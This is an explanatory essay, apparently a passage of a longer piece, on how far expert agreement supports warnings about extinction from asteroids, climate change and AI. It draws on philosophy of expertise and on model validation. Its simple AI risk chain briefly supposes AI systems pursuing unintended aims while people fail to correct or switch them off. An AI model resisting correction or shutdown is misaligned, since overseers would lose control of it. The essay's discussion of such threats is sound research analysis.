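# Expert consensus and expert disagreement about extinction threats: asteroids, climate change and AI

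## What is being compared when asteroids, climate change and AI are called extinction threats?

An extinction threat is a danger that could kill every human being. Lists of such threats commonly include a large asteroid impact, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) that people cannot control. *This is How the World Ends* (Common Dreams, 2015), a news report on a study by the Global Challenges Foundation, includes all three among twelve risks to human existence. In 2022 the United States Congress ordered an assessment of six catastrophic threats, including these three. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, carried it out, and their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), summarises the published research on each threat.

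Experts on asteroids, climate change and AI agree or disagree about different claims. Astronomers agree that a large enough impact could cause a mass extinction and that one is very unlikely this century. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, which is not a claim about extinction. AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone and about how to estimate the chance. Someone who contrasts "settled" climate science with "unsettled" AI risk may be comparing agreement about what is warming the planet with disagreement about the chance of extinction.

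Expert consensus means that nearly all the researchers who study a stated claim agree with it, which requires more than a majority in a poll. How strongly their agreement supports the claim depends on how they reached it.

### Extinction and global catastrophe

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Several surveys define it as the death of 10% of all people within five years. Today, that would be roughly 800 million deaths, with more than seven billion survivors. Other thresholds are far lower. Willis and colleagues quote a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. By that standard, they note, the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 was a global catastrophe, and cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, might be one too.

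People also define "existential risk" differently. Congress defined it as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work prompted much of the academic research on the subject, uses a wider definition that also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A misguided world government that nobody could ever remove would qualify, even if it killed no one. Some researchers also count a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. So two people who both call AI an existential risk may mean quite different outcomes. When Lloyd Austin, as US Secretary of Defense, called climate change an existential threat, his phrase alone didn't make clear whether he meant that everyone would die.

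A catastrophe can also lead to extinction indirectly. Willis and colleagues describe how a collapse of civilisation might leave survivors unable to stop a later asteroid or control existing nuclear materials and pathogens. They add that researchers know little about recovery from collapse, and that some scholars expect humanity would recover. Evidence that a danger could cause a collapse is therefore relevant to extinction, but showing that the collapse would lead to extinction requires further evidence.

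### Risk models

A risk model is any explicit way of reasoning from causes to the probability or size of a harm. It can be a set of equations or a chain of premises, and some models are little more than a formula. *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists' (2026) study of AI and global security, uses a formula that is standard in national security work, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Analysts can use such a formula to identify which quantities to consider, but they must get the values from elsewhere.

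Scientists can estimate how likely a catastrophic asteroid impact is, using a method that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. They then extend that relationship to large impacts that nobody has observed, and estimate the energy above which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues put the resulting intervals between impacts at about 100 years for objects 30 metres across, about 100,000 years for 300 metres, and about 10 million years for 3,000 metres, the size at which they expect global devastation. If impacts arrive at a steady average rate, the last figure implies that the chance of an impact of that size is about 1 in 100,000 per century.

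Climate models also use physical equations to calculate how heat, air and water move, but their long-range results depend partly on how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which can't be predicted from the laws of physics.

Arguments about extinction from AI usually take the form of a chain of premises. A simple version has four: people build systems more capable than themselves; those systems pursue aims that nobody intended; people fail to correct them or switch them off; the outcome kills everyone. Write these as A, B, C and D. The probability of extinction by this path is then

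P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Someone who gives each step a probability of 0.9 gets an overall probability of about 66%, while someone who gives each step 0.3 gets 0.8%, about eighty times less. Both use the same model, so the gap comes entirely from the values they put in, and they may have no record of past cases to show which values are right. A critic can also reject the model's form, for instance because it leaves out other paths to the same outcome or treats a gradual process as a few separate steps.

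Many mathematical models of AI address a narrower question than whether it could cause extinction. Some estimate when an AI system might match human abilities, which is only one input to a forecast of its effects. They assume the system would need roughly as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call those assumptions far more tenuous than the ones behind asteroid estimates, and point out that such models do not address the loss of human control.

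### Four claims in every warning

A warning about a threat usually contains several claims. The existence claim is that the danger can occur by a known mechanism. The likelihood claim gives its probability over a stated period. The severity claim describes how much harm it would cause, up to extinction, and the remedy claim describes what would prevent or reduce the danger.

Suppose a town lies below an old earth dam. The engineers who inspect it may all agree that seeping water can carry soil out of the dam until it collapses, because other dams have failed that way. But they may put the chance of collapse in the next fifty years anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000, since nobody knows the condition of the core. They may agree about which streets would flood, which depends on the terrain and the size of the reservoir, but disagree about how many people would die, which depends on whether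 a warning comes at noon or in the middle of the night. They may all favour lowering the water level, including those who think a collapse is improbable, because it costs little. The headline "Engineers agree the dam is dangerous" would be true, but residents couldn't tell from it whether to move.

In rough outline, expert opinion on the three threats looks like this:

| Threat | Existence | Likelihood | Severity | Remedy |
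|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Agreement: the geological record shows past impacts | Agreement: very low this century | Broad agreement: extinction possible | Agreement on early detection; deflection still experimental |
| Climate change | Agreement: people are warming the planet | Agreement on continued warming; doubt about extremes | Agreement on serious harm, not on extinction | Agreement on cutting emissions; dispute over geoengineering |
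| Advanced AI | Dispute over whether loss of control is possible | Dispute across orders of magnitude | Dispute: from social disruption to extinction | Dispute: from safer design to a pause |

The assessment by Willis and colleagues mostly fits this outline. They list human extinction among the possible consequences of a large asteroid impact. For climate change, they list death, disruption and damage to ecosystems, but not extinction. They put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, a figure that depends on assumptions about future emissions, and say such warming could have catastrophic outcomes. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and find little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. The AI remedies they list range from building safe systems to pausing development, but they list none for response and recovery because they consider the possible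 pathways and outcomes too uncertain. The assessment is one team's judgment based on a literature review, so it is good evidence about the state of the research, but the team did not count how many experts hold each view.

People arguing about AI often conflate the four claims. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 sceptics within effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people rank AI among the gravest risks. One interviewee said they would take the threat seriously only if they believed that there is a tipping point beyond which people can no longer prevent their own eradication, that nobody can detect it in advance, that humanity has not yet crossed it, that action today can lower the odds of reaching it, and that people can work out which action to take. The interviewee doubted that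 all of these were true and so was not very worried. But the last two conditions concern what people can do about the threat, so a person could reject both and still think extinction likely. One reader who commented on the interviews came close to that position, writing that the risk is high and that nothing short of a major cultural upheaval would reduce it.

### The thesis that modelling produces consensus

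Trötzmüller posted the interviews on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 July 2022. He also proposed a public library of answers to sceptics, like Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts false claims about climate change. The next day a reader who signed as Marshall doubted that this approach would work for AI. Marshall wrote that scientists broadly agree that people cause climate change, and asked whether experts agreed as strongly about existential risks from AI. Marshall also asked whether anyone had thoroughly refuted the sceptics' strongest arguments, and said that if not, more basic work should come first.

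Eli Rose, another reader, replied on 20 July that no equally strong consensus existed. Rose argued that AI risk is not a field of study in the way climate science is, so it is unclear who the relevant experts are. Technical AI researchers may be the best choice, Rose said, but they work on local progress in the technology and do not specialise in forecasting where it will lead. Marshall agreed, and added that consensus is easier to achieve about risks that "can be mathematically modeled with high historical accuracy", because they leave less to dispute. Marshall's examples were climate science and asteroid impacts.

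These are short forum comments, and neither writer offered data. Marshall also compares agreement on two different kinds of question. The climate consensus Marshall cites is about what causes warming, while the AI question is about existential risk, which involves likelihood and severity. A fair test would compare agreement about extinction from climate change with agreement about extinction from AI, or agreement about the cause of warming with agreement about some equally specific property of AI systems.

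Rose credited the point about fields to a post on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2021) makes the same argument in *AI timelines* about "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future. He put the chance of it at about 50% by 2060, and acknowledged that no robust consensus supported claims of this sort. He explained that the question doesn't belong to any one discipline. Answering it requires comparing computers with brains, projecting the cost of training large systems, studying the history of economic growth and judging how wrong past predictions about AI were, and no job or credential covers all of that. Karnofsky wrote that relying on AI developers alone would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they have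 some of the relevant knowledge but forecasting is a different activity from building. He also doubted that the question suits a university department, since it resembles predicting an election more than it resembles political science. He conceded that climate science is an academic field that does invest heavily in forecasts.

Karnofsky thought that waiting for a field to form could do too much harm, and that a hypothesis gets serious criticism only once people take it seriously. He was writing about the arrival of powerful AI, so his argument applies to extinction only indirectly. His argument and the forum exchange also predate ChatGPT, and far more people study AI risk now than in 2022. Yet in 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still sorted opinion on AI into three rival views: a mirage that invites hype, a normal technology that spreads through fallible institutions, and a power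 that may become autonomous and hard to control. People who disagree about which of these AI is will not easily agree on a risk model, because they disagree about what the model should describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, from the record of similar events, or by deduction, from a trusted theory of how the event comes about. Asteroid estimates draw on both, because an impact is a purely physical event. They find neither basis for AI, which leaves only personal judgment. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which people have tried to use as comparison cases, don't bear on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes how two people may start with very different guesses about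 the rate of asteroid impacts, but observations of the sky will pull both towards the same value, even without a catastrophic impact. There is not yet a comparable stream of data about AI that forces people with different starting assumptions to converge.

### Other explanations for agreement

Experts may agree or disagree for reasons that have little to do with models, such as the age of their field. Researchers need time to settle on terms, criticise one another and discard bad arguments, and Marshall's second comment describes AI risk as a field at a much earlier stage. If age explains the disagreement, AI experts should converge as their field matures. Marshall did not expect them to converge very far even then, which suggests that age was only part of the explanation.

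Incentives are another possible explanation. Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees distrusted researchers who call their own problem the most important in the world, because funding for that problem pays their salaries. One suspected that people who had spent years on the work would find it hard to admit that the danger was small. Companies that sell AI, on the other hand, have a commercial reason to play down the chance that their products will kill people. An incentive does not show that a belief is false, since astronomers who want new telescopes also have a reason to stress the danger from asteroids.

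Social pressure may also produce agreement. One interviewee traced most of the case for AI risk to a few respected thinkers, including Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and suspected an echo chamber. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They also think that giving a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to signal commitment within the AI safety community. Karnofsky himself agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. The interviews cannot show how strong such pressures are. Trötzmüller recruited only sceptics, mostly through online groups, did not count how often each argument came up, and warned that the sample was not representative. An echo chamber among people who fear AI would also not explain why AI researchers as a whole remain divided.

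Comparing different claims within the same field can help separate these explanations. Climate scientists work in similar institutions and under similar pressures whether they study the cause of recent warming or the odds that warming will destroy civilisation. If they agree on the cause but not on the odds, the age of their field cannot easily explain the difference, but the quality of the models and records might. If modelling matters as Marshall supposed, AI researchers should agree more closely about behaviour they can test in present systems than about extinction. The comparison is imperfect because incentives can also differ between claims. An AI company would lose far more from a consensus that its systems could end human life than from a consensus that they make mistakes.

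## When is agreement among experts evidence that they are right?

Agreement among experts supports a claim to the degree that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose someone who lives below an earth dam thinks its core is as likely to be leaking as sound, and then every engineer who inspects the dam reports a leak. The chance that they would all do so is perhaps 90% if the core is leaking and perhaps 10% if it is sound. Their agreement is nine times as likely if there is a leak, so by Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the resident should raise the odds of a leak from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

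Now suppose the engineers all read the same gauge, which often sticks. If the chance of a unanimous false alarm is 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the resident should put the chance of a leak at only 60%. If the engineers work for a firm that sells repairs and would report a leak whatever they found, the ratio is 1 and the resident has learned nothing. The engineers are unanimous in every version of the story, but the versions differ in how likely they were to agree if there was no leak, and news of a consensus rarely includes that figure.

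The starting probability matters too. A resident who initially put the chance of a leak at 1% should raise it to only about 8% after the most reliable of these reports.

### Independent and correlated judgments

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries that explains why a majority can be much more reliable than one judge. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each judge is right more than half the time, and that the judges err independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. And if the first judge is right 60% of the time and the other 100 copy that judge, the majority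 is also right only 60% of the time.

The philosopher Boaz Miller notes in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that it is hard to say which real groups meet these conditions, or even how to check. Experts on a new danger might well do worse than chance if they all learned the same mistaken theory.

Most groups lie somewhere between full independence and copying, and a formula from statistics shows how much that costs. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

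n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. The formula comes from the variance of an average, a measure of how far the average tends to stray from the truth. With independent errors, the variance shrinks in proportion to n. With correlated errors, part of each error is common to everyone, and averaging cannot remove that part. A modest correlation is enough to cancel most of the benefit of a large group:

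| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count for | 100 experts count for | 1,000 experts count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, no number of experts can provide more evidence than ten independent experts. Finding people who make different mistakes would help far more than adding people who make similar ones. If 1,000 experts came equally from two fields whose errors were unrelated, with the same correlation of 0.1 within each field, they would provide about as much evidence as nearly twenty independent experts.

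Nobody can calculate r, the correlation between experts' errors, from their opinions about an unknown quantity, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. A narrow spread of estimates doesn't help either, because estimates can be close together when the experts are all accurate or when they are all wrong in the same way.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an extreme case. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 of them, from 33 developers, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model's answer was averaged over five attempts. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle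 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. If the models' answers were independent estimates, their average would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is implausibly precise for a question like this.

Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgments. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include published polls of experts, and then adjust how the models respond. Of the explanations that came with the answers, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Adding the 241 models to a count of expert opinion would therefore count some of the same people twice. The answers do vary with the model's price, though. Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The newer models also agree more closely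 than the older ones. Kauk allows that the newer models might have better knowledge of their own abilities, but says that they may just share more training data.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

An outsider who hears two experts contradict each other usually can't settle the question directly. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five sources of evidence that such a novice could reasonably use to decide whom to trust: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

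The experts' arguments are the most obvious evidence for a novice to consider, but they are often the hardest to use because many of the premises are too technical for the novice to check. Goldman thinks a debate can still be informative. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages to do the same, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence, because a quick and fluent answer can come from coaching or a talent for debate as well as from command of the subject.

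Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes to show why independence matters. Suppose one expert accepts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Learning that she accepts it multiplies the odds that it is true by four. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view by a separate route, the odds are multiplied by four again, for a total factor of sixteen. A follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged, since the follower would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. The same holds for someone who adopts the first expert's opinion only 40% of the time, provided she is as likely to adopt it when it is wrong as when it is right.

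A second expert's opinion therefore counts as further evidence when that expert might have caught the first one's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or by looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons. Goldman thinks it is often fair to presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise one another. But he doesn't think a novice should simply side with the larger camp when experts disagree, since a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh it. If creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a novice to switch sides, because he takes creationists to depend more on their leaders.

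The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no link between two experts may treat them as independent. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. This matters for AI risk because one of the sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed traced most of the case for it to a few respected thinkers. If that is accurate, each later supporter adds evidence only to the extent that they tested the argument and could have rejected it.

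Credentials have the same weakness as agreement, because other experts award them. A degree shows that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods, but if those methods are bad, it is weak evidence that the person is right.

Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious, because a novice who seeks a second opinion within the field will get the same bias.

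Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check an expert's earlier answers themselves, because a question that once took expertise to answer can become easy with time. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who watches someone make many such predictions correctly can infer that the person knows something, without learning how the predictions work. The novice can then extend that trust to the people whom proven experts train and vouch for. But jurors and newspaper readers seldom have access to these records, and for some questions no records exist.

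### Miller's three conditions

Goldman looks at experts one by one, which Miller argues undervalues what a group can do together. Scientists divide up the work, rely on one another's results and argue their way to a shared conclusion. This makes them less independent but often improves the conclusion. Experts who never talk to one another may arrive at the same words for reasons that contradict each other.

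Miller asks instead what best explains a consensus. The experts may share knowledge, but they may also have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. They may share a prejudice or have misleading evidence, or they may have decided to present a united front. Leading geneticists did this in a 1956 report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They disagreed deeply about safe doses but kept this out of the report, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

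According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among experts when three conditions hold together, each of which is a matter of degree. The first, social calibration, is that the experts share standards of evidence and basic terms, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller's example of failure is the document governments adopted at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Delegates could endorse phrases such as "family planning" while understanding them differently. A joint warning about "existential risk" has the same problem if its signatories define the term differently.

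The second condition is apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that varied lines of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion. If several types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them. In the dam example, a dye test and a ground survey would strengthen the evidence more than another ten gauge readings would. The consilience is called "apparent" because experts can weigh mixed evidence in several defensible ways, which can give different answers.

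The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that secondhand smoke doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analyses that all turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies. The evidence is varied, but the companies' interests could have shaped all of it. Miller would trust the consensus only if it included researchers with no financial ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers. He also wants diversity of sex and ethnic background, because people who share a background often overlook the same alternatives. One objection is that physics and chemistry produced excellent theories when nearly all the scientists in those fields were European men. Miller replies that diversity comes in degrees, and that some theories of that period were less secure than they seemed.

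An outsider can only partly check whether a consensus meets these conditions. Funding and affiliations are often public, but it takes a specialist to judge whether several lines of evidence are really separate. A consensus that fails the conditions may still be correct. Miller concludes only that the agreement then gives an outsider no reason to believe the claim beyond the experts' own evidence.

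The historian of science Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on criticism. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she argues that scientific claims deserve trust when a community of specialists has examined them, through peer review, open argument and attempts to repeat the results, and agrees on what survives. She attributes the reliability of science to this process rather than to a single scientific method or the personal honesty of scientists. In terms of Bayes's theorem, criticism makes a consensus more informative because it lowers the chance that experts would still agree on a false claim. Oreskes also wants the community to be diverse. One of her examples of failure is the theory, popular among American physicians in the 1870s, that higher education would damage women's ability to bear children. The medical profession was almost entirely male, and women physicians who had evidence against the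 theory had little authority.

Oreskes also discusses eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Many scientists supported it, but some geneticists and social scientists opposed it at the time, so she denies that there was a scientific consensus. She is right about the dissent, but if we say that every agreement that turned out badly was never a true consensus, we can't use history to learn how often a consensus is wrong. Someone facing a present-day consensus can learn more by asking how much dissent there was in past cases that seemed just as settled, and how those cases turned out.

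### Solomon's doubts about consensus

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher of science, doubts that scientists should aim for consensus at all. As Miller summarises *Social Empiricism* (2001), Solomon holds that scientists are drawn to a theory by its success in experiments and predictions, but also by influences unrelated to that success, such as pride, ideology or a liking for simple explanations. Rival theories often each have some successes that the others lack. She thinks researchers should then divide their efforts among the rivals in proportion to those successes rather than unite behind one. A consensus is justified only when a single theory has all the successes, which she thinks is rare. She argues from historical cases that scientists have often reached agreement because several unrelated pressures happened to favour the same theory.

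The philosopher Aviezer Tucker gave the main reply in 2003. He accepted that agreement under threat proves nothing, as in the Soviet Union, where biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories risked being sent to labour camps. But he thought that when a large group agrees freely, and its members share no interest, ideology or bias that could account for their agreement, knowledge is the most likely explanation. Many different biases would be very unlikely to all lead to the same conclusion.

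Miller answers that such coincidences do happen, and gives stomach ulcers as an example. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. A prominent scientist had published an influential paper that appeared to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, and that theory's supporters had much lower standing. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking, while a bacterial infection would need only one course of antibiotics. These pressures were largely unrelated, but they all favoured the acid theory. In 1984 the physician Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

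Tucker had also argued that an agreement with any dissent is not a consensus, which would exclude most of Solomon's cases. Miller finds this too strict, since a few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, and hardly anyone concludes that the matter is open. Unanimity is also improbable, whatever leads people to agree. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to accept a claim, and they decide independently, the chance that all accept it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. Tucker's argument that many biases are unlikely to produce complete agreement therefore hardly applies to the wide but incomplete agreement that scientists usually reach.

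Solomon's case is strongest as advice to people who run and fund research, who can support several theories at once. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a valley needs to know what to believe today. Miller asks only what an outsider may infer from a consensus, not whether scientists should seek one. A reader can agree with Solomon about funding and still treat a well-tested consensus as strong evidence. But the ulcer case shows that an outsider should look for separate pressures that all favour the same answer, as well as for a single shared bias.

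### The conditions for expertise

The argument so far depends on each expert's judgment being worth something, but in some subjects long experience adds very little. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because some had studied fields such as physics, where they found skill, and others had studied fields such as clinical psychology, where they found error. In his review, astronomers, chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The experts who did well tended to work on things that stay the same and on predictable problems, and they found out whether they had been right.

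Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two requirements for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Neonatal nurses who see many sick infants, and soon find out which ones had an infection, can learn to recognise infections before a blood test detects them. Traders have much less chance of learning to predict a share price, because the price already reflects whatever useful information is public.

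Experts can even learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them and making his own predictions come true. His confidence could not have revealed the mistake, because confidence depends more on whether the available information forms a coherent story than on how good the information is. An expert can therefore be very sure on the basis of thin, repetitive evidence.

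Expertise also varies within a profession. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good at checking accounts may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this. A person's standing in a field is therefore a poor guide to how well they can answer a question at its edge. Kahneman and Klein also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They believe the experts did no better because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

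Extinction forecasters can't build up the kind of record that Goldman recommends, or correct themselves as a nurse does, because human extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to record it if it did. Survival also provides little evidence about whose forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 20% per century and another at 1%, and each spreads it evenly over time. The first gives humanity about a 97.8% chance of surviving any given decade, and the second about 99.9%. A decade without extinction therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.02.

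Experts on extinction threats can still have real skill in parts of the problem. An AI researcher may learn within days whether a change to a system improved it, which is a reason to trust what the researcher says about how such systems behave. But the same researcher has had no practice predicting whether governments would manage to switch off a dangerous system, so that trust doesn't extend to their views on this question. Each premise in an argument about extinction can require different expertise, and for some premises there may be no experts in Kahneman and Klein's sense.

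A lack of feedback probably also makes experts' estimates less independent. When events don't correct their estimates, experts learn mainly from one another's, so a field may come to agree more closely without becoming more accurate. Experts on an event that has never happened therefore can't rely on trained intuition to support their conclusions, however many of them share it. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and experts can also reach conclusions by explicit calculation, with assumptions that others can examine and test one at a time. Agreement on the result then deserves about as much trust as those tests justify placing in the calculation.

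## How can a model be tested against a catastrophe that has not happened?

A model of a catastrophe usually has implications that people can check before the catastrophe happens. For example, a calculation that gives an earth dam a 1% chance of collapsing each year may also imply how much water should seep through it after heavy rain. If engineers measure twice that much seepage, they know that something in the calculation is wrong.

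### Falsifiability and the Duhem problem

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* explains the basic logic. If a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, the theory must be false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If the prediction is true, the theory has passed that test but could still fail a later one.

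A theory rarely implies a prediction by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists also need auxiliary assumptions about their instruments, the starting conditions and anything else that might affect the result. A failed prediction shows that the theory or one of these assumptions is false, but not which. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew of all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

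Defenders can therefore rescue almost any model by blaming an auxiliary assumption. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan replies that a rescue can be logically possible but unreasonable, and quotes Duhem himself in support. Blaming an unseen planet for the orbit of Uranus was reasonable because astronomers could look for the planet. Likewise, if the engineers blame a blocked drain for their wrong seepage figure, someone can inspect the drain. If they offer a new excuse after every failure and nobody can check the excuses, residents should trust the model less, even though no single failure refutes it.

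Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to test because no single event can strictly contradict them. A forecast that gives a large asteroid impact a 1 in 100,000 chance this century doesn't rule out an impact next year, but such an impact would be strong evidence for a rival forecast of 1 in 10. Researchers therefore test these forecasts by comparing how likely each one made the observed events.

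Critics sometimes call a warning untestable, which can mean several things. A claim is untestable in principle if no observation could count for or against it, such as the claim that a dam has a flaw that never affects anything. Other claims are merely untested, such as a claim about the dam's core when nobody has drilled into it yet. Some claims can be tested directly only by the disaster itself. "The dam will fail if the water reaches the top" is falsifiable, but the direct test could flood the valley. If a prediction says that a certain event would kill everyone, people could learn that it was wrong, but nobody would survive to confirm it. The common charge that AI risk is unfalsifiable could mean any of these.

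### Verification, validation and confirmation

Engineers who build computer models usually distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that the program does what its designers intended, while validation is checking its output against observations, for a stated purpose. Engineers verify a flood model by showing that it solves its equations correctly, and they validate it by showing that its water levels match measured ones closely enough to plan an evacuation. A verified model can still fail validation if its equations are wrong.

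Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, use "verification" in a much stronger sense, to mean proof that a model is true. They argue that no model of a natural system can be proved true, because the proof would require a closed system in which the modeller has correctly included everything that affects the result. Mathematics can meet this condition, but groundwater models can't, because modellers measure the rock in a few places and estimate the rest. Drilling enough holes to measure all of it could change how the water flows.

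A match with observations cannot prove that a model is correct either. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors within one model can cancel each other out. Oreskes and her co-authors compare treating a match as proof to hearing someone promise to stay at home if it rains, finding them at home, and concluding that it must be raining. Matching observations can only partially confirm a model, by making it more probable. They confirm it more strongly when they are numerous and varied.

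The paper was partly a response to how American officials described models of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The three authors feared that the public would take this language as a guarantee of safety, and preferred that modellers simply report how well a model fits the data.

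Much of the disagreement with engineers is about terminology. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that verification, in the engineering sense, can be done with a high degree of confidence. They see validation as the main obstacle to reliable predictions, which is close to what worries Oreskes and colleagues. Ecologists had the same trouble with terms. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others thought a model could only be invalidated.

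A more substantial reply is that a model doesn't need to be proved true. Newton's theory is strictly false, but engineers use it to build bridges because its errors are too small to matter there. No claim about the natural world can be proved with certainty, so a lack of proof doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. People need to know whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose. Oreskes and colleagues answer that someone must decide what counts as accurate enough, and that a regulator's standard may itself be wrong. This is a particular problem for models of extinction, because they have to predict events far outside the range in which anyone has checked them.

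### Six indirect tests

Researchers can test the parts of a model separately. For example, engineers can measure in a laboratory how quickly running water wears away soil from the dam. But these tests can miss how the parts work together, or a part that nobody thought to include. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives examples of both. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory but left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

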